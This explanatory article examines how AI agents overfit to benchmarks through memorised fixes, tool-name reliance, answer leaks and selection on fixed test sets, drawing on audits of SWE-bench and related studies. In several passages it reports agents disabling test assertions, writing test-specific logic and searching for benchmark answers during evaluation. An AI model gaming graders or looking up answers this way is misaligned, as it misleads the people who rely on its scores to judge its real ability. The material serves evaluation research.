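# How AI agents overfit to their tests: benchmarks, tool interfaces and graders

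## What does it mean for an AI agent to overfit to a test?

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task in several steps, calling software tools and reading their results. Developers compare agents by running them on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Companies that want to use an agent often use its score to predict how well it will do real work. An agent overfits to a benchmark when features of the test that real work does not share raise its score, which makes the prediction too high. These features can include tasks the agent has seen before, familiar tool names and quirks of the grader.

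The difference between chatbots and agents is a matter of degree. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) considers a system more "agentic" when its surroundings are more complex, when it needs less supervision, and when the language model, rather than a fixed program, decides what happens next. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they change their surroundings. A grader can mark a chatbot's answer by reading it, but to test an agent that rebooks flights, someone has to build a simulated airline for it to work on.

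### One run, from prompt to score

The company Sierra launched τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, in June 2024. In one airline task, the agent under test serves a customer played by a second language model. The customer's instructions are to ask for a flight to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day and, if the airline cannot change the booking, to ask for a cancellation and a new booking. The agent instead receives the current time (3 p.m. on 15 May 2024), the airline's rules, and a list of tools such as `get_reservation_details`, `cancel_reservation` and `book_reservation`. Under the rules, nobody may modify a basic-economy ticket or cancel one more than 24 hours after booking.

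The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic-economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. the day before. It cannot modify the flight, but only 21 hours have passed, so the rules still allow it to cancel and rebook. If it does, the airline's database will show the old reservation cancelled and a new one in place. A program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have left and records a pass or a fail. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes.

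*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool schema as a declaration of the functions an agent may call, with their names, descriptions and arguments, and stresses that the same actions can be offered through different schemas. A shop's `modify_order` tool could be split into several narrower tools, or merged into one large tool that takes the kind of action as an argument, and the shop could still process the same orders. If an agent's success differs systematically between such equivalent schemas, the paper calls the difference schema bias.

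An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, also known as a scaffold. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts prompts, memory, tool interfaces and parsers as parts of the harness. A parser turns the model's text into a tool call. If the model writes a call with a stray comma, a strict parser rejects the call and a permissive one repairs it, so the same output can fail in one harness and succeed in another. A test of an agent is therefore always a test of the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

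The grader is whatever turns the agent's work into a score. In the airline task it is a program that inspects the database, because an agent can tell a customer that a flight is booked without having booked it. In other tests the grader is a person, or a language model acting as judge. Any of these can make mistakes. A Princeton page on the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. An agent that passes a task with a wrong key has matched the key without serving the customer. Sierra has since put corrections into a successor, τ³-bench. Errors can also lower an agent's score. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of one flight-booking task and reached a better result for the customer, but the grader marked it as a failure.

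### From overfitted models to overfitted agents

Overfitting had an exact meaning in machine learning long before today's AI agents. A model's training error, R_emp, is its average error on the examples used to fit it. Its generalisation error, R, is its expected error on new examples from the same source. Overfitting shows up as a large gap, R − R_emp, meaning that the model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones.

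The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning illustrates the gap with two students. Ellie memorises the answers to past exams. Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets 90% of questions right whether or not she has seen them before. Ellie scores 100% if the exam reuses old questions, but may freeze if the questions are new.

The standard protection against overfitting is to keep a separate set of test data and use it only to measure performance. Benchmarks grew out of this practice. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reports critics' complaint that researchers may overfit to the benchmark itself over time, with models that exploit quirks of its data. Test data can expose a model that has overfitted to its training data, but, as *Dive into Deep Learning* puts it, "if we overfit the test data, how would we ever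 know?"

An agent's test has many more quirks to exploit than a set of labelled photographs does, because it comes with tools, rules, a simulated world and a grader. So the classical definition needs stretching. A useful way to do it is to split the score in two:

measured score = carry-over part + test-bound part

An agent's success on a test can be divided into a carry-over part, which would survive under equivalent new conditions, and a test-bound part, which depends on the particulars of that test. Conditions are equivalent if the correct solution stays the same. For example, an airline's cancellation tool might get a new name while the customer, the request and the airline's rules do not change. A change like this is called a perturbation.

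Which tasks count as "equivalent" depends on what people claim the agent can do. An agent may excel at a Python benchmark but be unable to program in any other language, and Kapoor and colleagues say that whether this matters depends on what the agent is for. They distinguish benchmarks for one fixed distribution of tasks, for one task under shifting conditions (such as a booking site with a new layout), for any task in a domain, and for work across domains. The wider the claim, the more the held-out test tasks should differ from the ones developers can see. An agent that books flights well on one website can therefore be sound for that job but badly overfitted as a "web agent".

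The score on its own cannot reveal how large the two parts are, since it supplies one number for two unknowns. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, work this out for trajectory fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate recorded runs of a stronger agent. The model may learn what each tool does. Or it may learn to reproduce patterns of calls tied to particular names and formats. Both routes can lead to the same score on the original interface. What separates them is a second measurement in an environment E′ that differs from the original E only in its interface:

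Δ = Score(E) − Score(E′)

In an invented example, agents A and B each solve 60 of 100 airline tasks. A tester then renames every tool, so that `cancel_reservation` becomes `void_booking`, but leaves the tool descriptions, customers, rules and database unchanged.

| | Original names | New names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Agent B | 60% | 21% | 39 points |

With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could explain A's gap. B's gap, however, is about six times the standard error of the difference between its two scores. Of the 60 tasks B originally solved, it solved at most 21 after the renaming, and perhaps fewer, because some of its later successes may have been on tasks it had failed under the old names.

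A also serves as a control, because its score should have dropped too if the new names had made the tasks harder for every agent. Gu and colleagues use models without the fine-tuning in the same way, and most of those models' scores held steady while the fine-tuned agents' scores fell sharply. But A's 58% doesn't establish its ability, since the renaming measured only reliance on names and A might have memorised half the tasks. A second score of this kind is still evidence, and it takes little effort to obtain. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a score from a perturbed interface next to every success rate.

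### What an agent can fit, and where

Tool names are only one of the things an agent can fit.

| Feature of the test | What reliance on it looks like | A change that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | The agent reproduces a known fix for a known software bug | New tasks of the same kind |
| Tool names and structure | The agent calls a tool by a name that the schema no longer lists | Renamed, merged or split tools |
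| Wording | The agent copes with a request only in the benchmark's usual phrasing | A paraphrase |
| Answer format | The agent succeeds only with the one output template it has practised | A different template, clearly explained |
| Grader | The agent writes in a style that a judge model favours | Another judge, or a person who checks the work |

The simulated world can also reveal information that helps an agent pass the test. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* warns about benchmarks that list the permitted actions or put objects in places an agent can learn to predict. The warning was prompted by ALFWorld, a benchmark of household chores in text form. An agent that has learned where mugs are kept in a particular simulated house does not have to search for them.

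Fitting to a test can happen in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The clearest example is trajectory fine-tuning, in which developers train their model on recorded runs of a stronger agent. If those runs took place in a benchmark's environment and the developers later test their model there, its training data already included the description of the environment, the list of tools and the format of the tool calls.

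Overfitting can also happen in the harness, with no training at all. In 2024 an agent named STeP led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written policies for the specific tasks in the benchmark. To reach a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, the agent added `/user/user_name` to the site's address, which would stop working if the site changed its address format. This design was reasonable for the developers' goal of handling fixed tasks known in advance, but anyone who read the leaderboard as a ranking of general web agents would have been misled. In the extreme case, a lookup table could score 100% on many agent benchmarks, since most have only a few hundred tasks.

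Finally, choosing among versions of an agent can cause adaptive overfitting. Suppose a team tries thirty prompts on the same benchmark and keeps the one with the best result. Some of that prompt's lead probably comes from suiting those particular tasks, even though nobody copied an answer.

"Agentic overfitting" is a loose label for all of these mechanisms. A memorised bug fix, a hard-coded web address and a lucky prompt have different causes, and a check that catches one can miss the others. Saying that an agent "overfits" is therefore only informative if the claim specifies what the agent has fitted and where.

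### Contamination, reward hacking, noise and lack of ability

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes its effects as similar to overfitting and memorisation, and it can inflate scores. But contamination and overfitting can each occur without the other. STeP's policies overfit without relying on contamination, and a model may be trained on a benchmark's answers without retaining them. Kapoor and colleagues consider overfitting a much more serious problem for agents, because developers can program knowledge of the test directly into the harness.

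The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses "contamination" in a wider sense, applying the term "solution contamination" whenever a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution. Its examples include models that searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking challenges while taking the test. Because this kind of leak happens during the run, it can help even a model whose training data is uncontaminated.

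CAISI distinguishes this from "grader gaming", more commonly called reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high mark without doing the task as intended. In CAISI's logs, models disabled the assertions in a coding task, which are checks that stop a faulty program, or wrote special logic for the tests. An agent may find such a trick the first time it encounters a grader, in which case it has not overfitted. Grader gaming also becomes overfitting when training or selection repeatedly rewards the trick, until the agent habitually uses it on that grader.

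Random variation, rather than overfitting, is often the reason for a good score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real bugs in Python projects. With three models and two harnesses, a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked, so a lead of two or three points may be noise. Repeating the test distinguishes noise from overfitting, because averaging many runs reduces the noise but leaves an overfitted agent's score inflated. Selection can turn noise into overfitting, though. If a team keeps the best of thirty noisy results, the published score reflects luck as well as merit.

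Agents also fail tasks simply because they are not good enough. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, group the failures in 27 papers into six clusters. Five concern things agents do badly, such as filling in a tool's arguments or keeping to a plan over a long task, and only the sixth concerns faulty measurement. In the invented example, both agents failed 40 tasks under the original names, and overfitting to those names does not explain those failures.

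A drop in score on a new test is harder to interpret, because the new test may just be harder. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt a famous image recognition test, and accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points. They split such a drop into adaptation to the old test, a difference between the two sources of data, and sampling error. They note that with a single model, it is unclear how to tell adaptation from a difference in the data. Results from many models suggested that the new images were harder, since the ranking barely changed and the better models lost less. Renaming an agent's tools partly avoids this problem, because the tasks stay the same. But the new names can themselves be awkward, so B's 39 points would be much weaker evidence without A's 2 for comparison.

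## How do agents come to know a benchmark's tasks and answers?

An agent's model may have learned a benchmark's answers in training, or the agent may look them up on the web during the test. Both are easy when a benchmark consists of public material. SWE-bench, for example, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that programmers have already resolved. Their solution, the discussion around it and the release notes that announced it are all public, and companies train language models on large amounts of such text.

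### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of the original benchmark. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. AI companies then used the benchmark widely to report progress. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

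The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. After it edits the code, a program runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other checks that existing features still work. The agent passes the task only if every test passes. The programmers who made the original fix, known as the gold patch, wrote the tests to check that particular change, so a different but equally correct fix can fail.

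OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- 35.5% had narrow tests, which insist on details of the solution that the task description does not specify.
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check for features that the description does not ask for.
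- 5.1% had other faults.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has narrow tests. The issue is a request to show type hints in diagrams, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different one fails with an import error. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has wide tests. The original programmer fixed three problems with one function at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one.

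The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI had picked because o3 struggled with them. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and left 362 tasks unchecked. Auditing tasks that a model often fails helps find tests that reject correct work, but it is likely to miss tests that accept bad work, since agents tend to pass those.

### How a remembered detail becomes a point

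Faulty tests lower the score of an agent that has only the task description to work from, but an agent whose model has memorized the original fix can still pass. OpenAI first noticed signs of this memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. An agent could write code that behaves as described and still fail because it gave the parameter another name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that there was an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django had introduced the parameter in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model knew the release notes.

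GPT-5.2 could have learned the name from any text about the new features of Django 4.1, without having seen SWE-bench or even the patch. Removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data would therefore not have prevented this. Narrow tests also distort comparisons between agents. If two agents program equally well, the one whose model was trained on more text about Django will pass more of these tasks.

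### Probing models for remembered fixes

To look for contamination more broadly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained, from "none" to "strong". Since GPT-5 had the solutions, its questions could have revealed them, so a second judge checked the strong cases for such leaks. OpenAI staff then manually reviewed the examples that the company published.

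Some of the three published examples are more convincing than others. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and reproduced details of the description and the patch, including the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. It is hard to see how it could have done so without seeing the task or the fix beforehand.

Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a comment word for word. But the fix deleted that comment and the code beneath it. Both were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and an agent taking the test can read them there. This example is better evidence that Claude had seen Astropy's code than that it knew the answer.

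GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It replied with the two lines that the real fix added, but put them too early in the function, where they would block a login that supplies an e-mail address in place of a username. OpenAI describes the reply as the exact gold patch. A competent programmer might have written the same check from the hint alone.

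OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. The Gemini example supports this well for one model. But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks received each rating, so its audit does not show how many fixes a typical model remembers.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks built in a similar way. The same probing had found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

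In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and labelled 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

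OpenAI had seen many of the faults before. It now called narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". It also found misleading prompts and low-coverage tests. Low-coverage tests raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass, whereas most of the other faults lower scores.

This second audit looked for broken tasks and did not test for contamination, so it does not by itself show that any model had memorised SWE-Bench Pro. However, the best score was 80.3%, and no agent could have scored above 72.6% if all 200 broken tasks had been impossible. The top-scoring agent must therefore have passed at least 56 of them. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, but the first process found that fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. In the remaining cases, the agent may have guessed an unstated detail from the conventions of the surrounding code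 or remembered it, and the audit does not distinguish between the two.

### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

A model's recall means more when there is a baseline to compare it with. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code and no list of files. The models had to name a file that the real fix had changed. They did this for tasks in SWE-bench Verified and for several comparison sets. The results for o3, the most accurate model on SWE-bench Verified, were:

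| Source of the issues | Correct file | Correct file, leaving out issues that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

The 55% in the bottom row shows how high a score general knowledge can produce. The other projects include NumPy and PyTorch, which are about as well known as the SWE-bench projects. An issue that names a class is also a strong clue for anyone who knows how a project arranges its files. Only the amount by which a score exceeds such a baseline could be evidence of memorised tasks.

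Liang and colleagues attribute the 17-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and newer issues from the same projects to memorization of particular tasks. That is plausible, but engineers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which make the file that needs fixing easier to find. The newer issues also involve newer code, which may be less common in a model's training data even if the data contains no benchmark tasks.

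In another experiment, they deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer matched the real fix (a token is a word or part of a word). For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. The higher overlap on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain by clear descriptions, which help a programmer write a correct function but not necessarily the same one.

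Finally, they showed eight models only the code just before each fix and asked them to continue it. The continuation exactly matched at least one changed block on 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks, depending on the model. This experiment had no comparison set, and a changed block can be very short, so some of the matches may be coincidence. None of the three experiments measured whether the models fixed more bugs because of what they had memorized.

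### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with web access may be able to look up a benchmark's answers instead of remembering them. Researchers who read the logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large collection of agent test runs, found agents searching online for the benchmark they were being tested on. In other cases, the answers are in files that the agent can open on the test machine.

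Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web before answering medical exam questions. They distinguish three kinds of leak. In the mildest, the search results include pages connected with the benchmark, which the researchers detected by matching web addresses against a list. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question but not the answer. They detected these pages by measuring the longest stretch of text each shared with the question. In the most serious, the page also contains the answer, and they used a judge model to detect these pages. On one benchmark that people had also labelled, the judge found 83.3% of the leaked answers, with no false positives.

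Leaked answers were common on older benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch came across the answers to almost a quarter of the questions. On those questions, its working answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found the leak and 79% of the time just after. Finding a page with only the question did not reliably help.

The effect on overall scores was much smaller. The researchers reported that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. But they detected leaked answers for only three of those questions, which could have added at most two percentage points. Another agent, Gemini Deep Research, visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from the medical benchmark MedQA. It scored 99% with web search, but it scored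 97% even without it, so the leaks could add very little.

Some agents work out which test they are taking. Anthropic reported this of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. After improving its detection of what it calls unintended solutions, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a multi-agent version, it blocked the pages that leaked answers and reran 11 affected questions. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic put the corrections for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.55 and 0.71 points. These corrections cover only cases an earlier check had missed, so they understate how much unintended solutions would have raised the scores without any checks.

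### Knowing the kind of question

A model can also benefit from knowing a benchmark without having seen the test questions. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, found an example in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles are grids of coloured squares, which the organisation's software sends to models as grids of numbers. The prompts contain no mention of ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those numbers.

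Official ARC scores come from a private set of puzzles, so the model had probably not memorised the answers. But ARC Prize thinks a model trained on a lot of public ARC material can still overfit if the private puzzles are too similar to the public ones. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025*, calls this "knowledge-dependent overfitting". ARC Prize believes this overfitting helps models solve the puzzles but is "not precisely sure how much". The colour coding shows that the model was familiar with the format, but knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle, so we can't tell from this how much, if at all, the model benefited.

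Agents can also answer some questions on web-search tests from general knowledge. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers gave agents BrowseComp questions with their search tools switched off. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of them correctly within four attempts. The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models tested scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones.

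The researchers do not call all of this contamination. A model that has read widely can know the answer to a question it has never seen. That knowledge helps someone who wants correct answers, but it becomes a problem when people take the score as a measure of how well the agent can find things it doesn't know.

### How many points does memory add?

A model that recites a fix has seen that fix or something close to it, but it might have solved the task without it. The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 passed suggest roughly how much memory could add to a score, since they are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI published the reasoning for only one of them, and some of the other passes may have been good guesses. Memory could also have helped on ordinary tasks, where a pass would not look suspicious. OpenAI reports evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they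 saw in training, but gives no figure for the difference.

Disguising the tasks is one way to estimate the effect. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first checked what models remembered about SWE-bench Verified. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece, without any code, and watched for the models to mention details they had not yet been told. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

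The researchers then changed how the projects looked without changing what the code did. They reworded the issues, reordered parts of files, rewrote some code near the bug, and renamed files, functions and classes. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, could become `LedgerSuite`. Software between the agent and the project translated the names back whenever the agent ran a command.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop |
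|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

Gemini's drop can't be compared directly with the other models' drops, because Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. They also tested each change separately on the other three models. Rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2 points, while changing only the names lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4. Agents also worked longer on the disguised projects, mostly to find their way around. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

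The disguise might also lower scores by making the code harder for anyone to understand, since `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for something that handles database queries. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.27%. This is useful evidence but not decisive, because the model solved only 19 of these tasks before the disguise. Losing the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant solving four or five fewer, which is close to what chance could hide.

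*What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports an even larger effect on finding the faulty file. The model Qwen2.5-14B chose the right file for 62.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, but for only 42.0% after the researchers replaced the file paths with aliases. Again, part of the drop may not come from memory, since a model can infer what a file is for from a good name even if it has never seen the code.

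Disguising a project removes remembered answers, but it also takes away the benefit of knowing the project well. An agent's knowledge of Django, for example, would be just as useful to a company that runs its website on Django. For that company, some of the 6 to 14 points belong to the carry-over part of the score, but nearly all of them are test-bound for a company with private code that no model has seen. Epoch AI, a research group, also questions whether results on SWE-bench Verified extend to closed-source projects.

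Another approach is to remove the tasks that a model seems to have memorised and recalculate the scores. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April 2026. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the model's system card, Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over other models on three versions of SWE-bench however strict the filter was. This is good evidence that memorised patches do not explain the lead. It doesn't show how many points memorisation adds to any one model's score, because the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than those removed.

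Measuring directly how training on a benchmark's material affects a model's score would require giving the same test to two versions of the model, one trained with that material and one without it. Neither of OpenAI's audits includes this comparison.

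## Can repeated tuning on one fixed test inflate scores without any leak?

Repeated tuning on one fixed test, known as adaptive overfitting, can inflate an agent's score even if no model was trained on the test. Suppose a team runs its agent with ten different prompts on the same 500 tasks and publishes the highest score. A prompt can come first because it is good or because it did well on those tasks by chance, and picking the highest score favours both.

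### The best of ten equal versions

The effect is easiest to calculate if all ten versions are equally good. Say each of them would solve p = 50% of all tasks of this kind. Its score on n randomly chosen tasks then varies around 50% with a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This comes to 2.2 points for 500 tasks and 7.1 points for 50. A single version is as likely to score above 50% as below it, but the best of several versions will usually score above it. On average, the highest of K independent scores exceeds the true rate by κ × SE, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as 1.03 for four versions and 1.77 for sixteen. For ten versions it is 1.54, so the winner's expected score is:

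- on 500 tasks, 50% + 1.54 × 2.2 points = 53.4%
- on 50 tasks, 50% + 1.54 × 7.1 points = 60.9%

On a new set of tasks, the winner would fall back to about 50%. The inflation depends much more on the number of tasks than on the number of versions tried. With 500 tasks, trying 100 versions instead of ten raises the expected inflation from 3.4 to 5.6 points. Cutting the benchmark from 500 tasks to 50 triples the expected inflation.

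### Shared tasks and real differences

This calculation assumes that the ten scores are independent, as though the team had tested each version on its own random set of tasks. But the team tests every version on the same tasks. If the set happens to contain many easy ones, all ten scores rise together, and choosing the best version doesn't add to that shared luck. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation from selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 it halves, to 1.7 points on 500 tasks and 5.4 on 50. If all ten versions pass and fail exactly the same tasks, selection causes no inflation.

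Versions usually differ in quality too, so part of the winner's lead is real. In the model that Hu and Tang use, the real share is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the spread of the versions' true success rates and e is the noise they do not share. Suppose the true rates of ten versions have a standard deviation of 2.2 points and the noise is independent:

| | 500 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's expected lead over the average version | 4.9 points | 11.4 points |
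| Part of that lead that is real | 2.4 points | 1.0 point |

The smaller benchmark produces the more impressive lead and the worse choice.

The same effect occurs on public leaderboards, where the versions come from competing developers. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect for SWE-bench Verified, using results from 173 agents. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, ranked all the agents on that sample, and measured how far the top agent's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result to 500 tasks. Because each sample is the same for every agent, the method accounts for the fact that agents on the leaderboard are tested on the same tasks.

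The top score at the time was 79.2%, and luck had inflated it by an estimated 0.9 points. That is well below the 3.4 points from the simple calculation, but larger than seven of the record's 13 increases in 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The method treats the list of agents as fixed, so it leaves out versions that developers tried and discarded before submitting one. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the record has since reached 97%. At that level, the standard error on 500 tasks is only 0.8 points, which leaves less room for luck.

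### When each version builds on the last result

Teams usually look at the scores, change the best version and test again, rather than writing all their versions in advance. Hu and Tang automated this process with small Qwen models. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its own instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The tasks were classifying questions and customer requests and solving school mathematics problems, which are much simpler than agents' work. The final score on the fixed set exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

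Someone who sets out to exploit the feedback can gain far more. In a contest with 500 yes-or-no questions whose answers are secret, a participant could submit 100 sheets of random guesses and note the scores. The best sheet will probably get about 56%. But if the participant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then submits the majority vote of all 100 sheets, the result should be about 64%, even though the participant knows nothing about the subject.

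*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that limits what participants can learn in this way. It stores each participant's best published score. When a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed amount η, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old score, and the participant learns only that the submission was not clearly better. A published score can improve only about 1/η times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the secret answers.

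Blum and Hardt proved a bound on the gap between the published score and the true performance of the participant's best submission so far. For k submissions and n test examples, and with a suitable step, the gap is very likely to stay within the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

however cleverly participants use the feedback. Since k appears only inside a logarithm, extra submissions do little harm. On an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow with √k. They also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n).

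The guarantee is weak for benchmarks as small as those for agents. With 500 tasks and 100 submissions, the expression equals 0.28, or 28 points, before multiplying by its constant factor. The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also needs an organiser who controls the scoring. If a benchmark's tasks and grader are public, developers can run it on their own computers and see every score.

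### Missing holdouts

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks to see whether they had a suitable holdout, a set of test tasks that nobody who builds or tunes the agent can see. What counts as suitable depends on how general an agent the benchmark is meant to identify:

| What the benchmark is for | What developers should not see | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|
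| One fixed distribution of tasks | Further tasks from that distribution | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions | Examples under changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in a domain | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Work across domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

The count was generous because it included benchmarks whose creators had only said they intended to add a holdout. Seven of the 17 had neither a holdout nor an announced plan for one.

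WebArena was one of the benchmarks without hidden tasks, so its results couldn't show how much of STeP's leading score came from hard-coded rules. None of those rules would have applied to unfamiliar websites. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark designers responsible for preventing such shortcuts, because designing a test that blocks them is much easier than inspecting every agent.

### Agents that tune agents

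Developers now delegate some of this tuning to coding agents. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents, called builders, can build other agents. In the "Creation" tasks, a builder receives a written specification and two example cases. It can submit its work up to ten times and gets feedback on the examples. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six cases the builder has not seen. In 11 of 50 attempts, the builder ended with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

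Overfitting is only one reason for this gap. The researchers analysed 270 runs on unseen cases across the Creation tasks. Of these, 157 failed before a judge could assess the work, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. Some agents, for example, tried to install software in a folder they could not write to, which is an engineering fault. The unseen cases also covered parts of the specification that the examples left out, so an agent could do worse on them without having overfitted to the examples.

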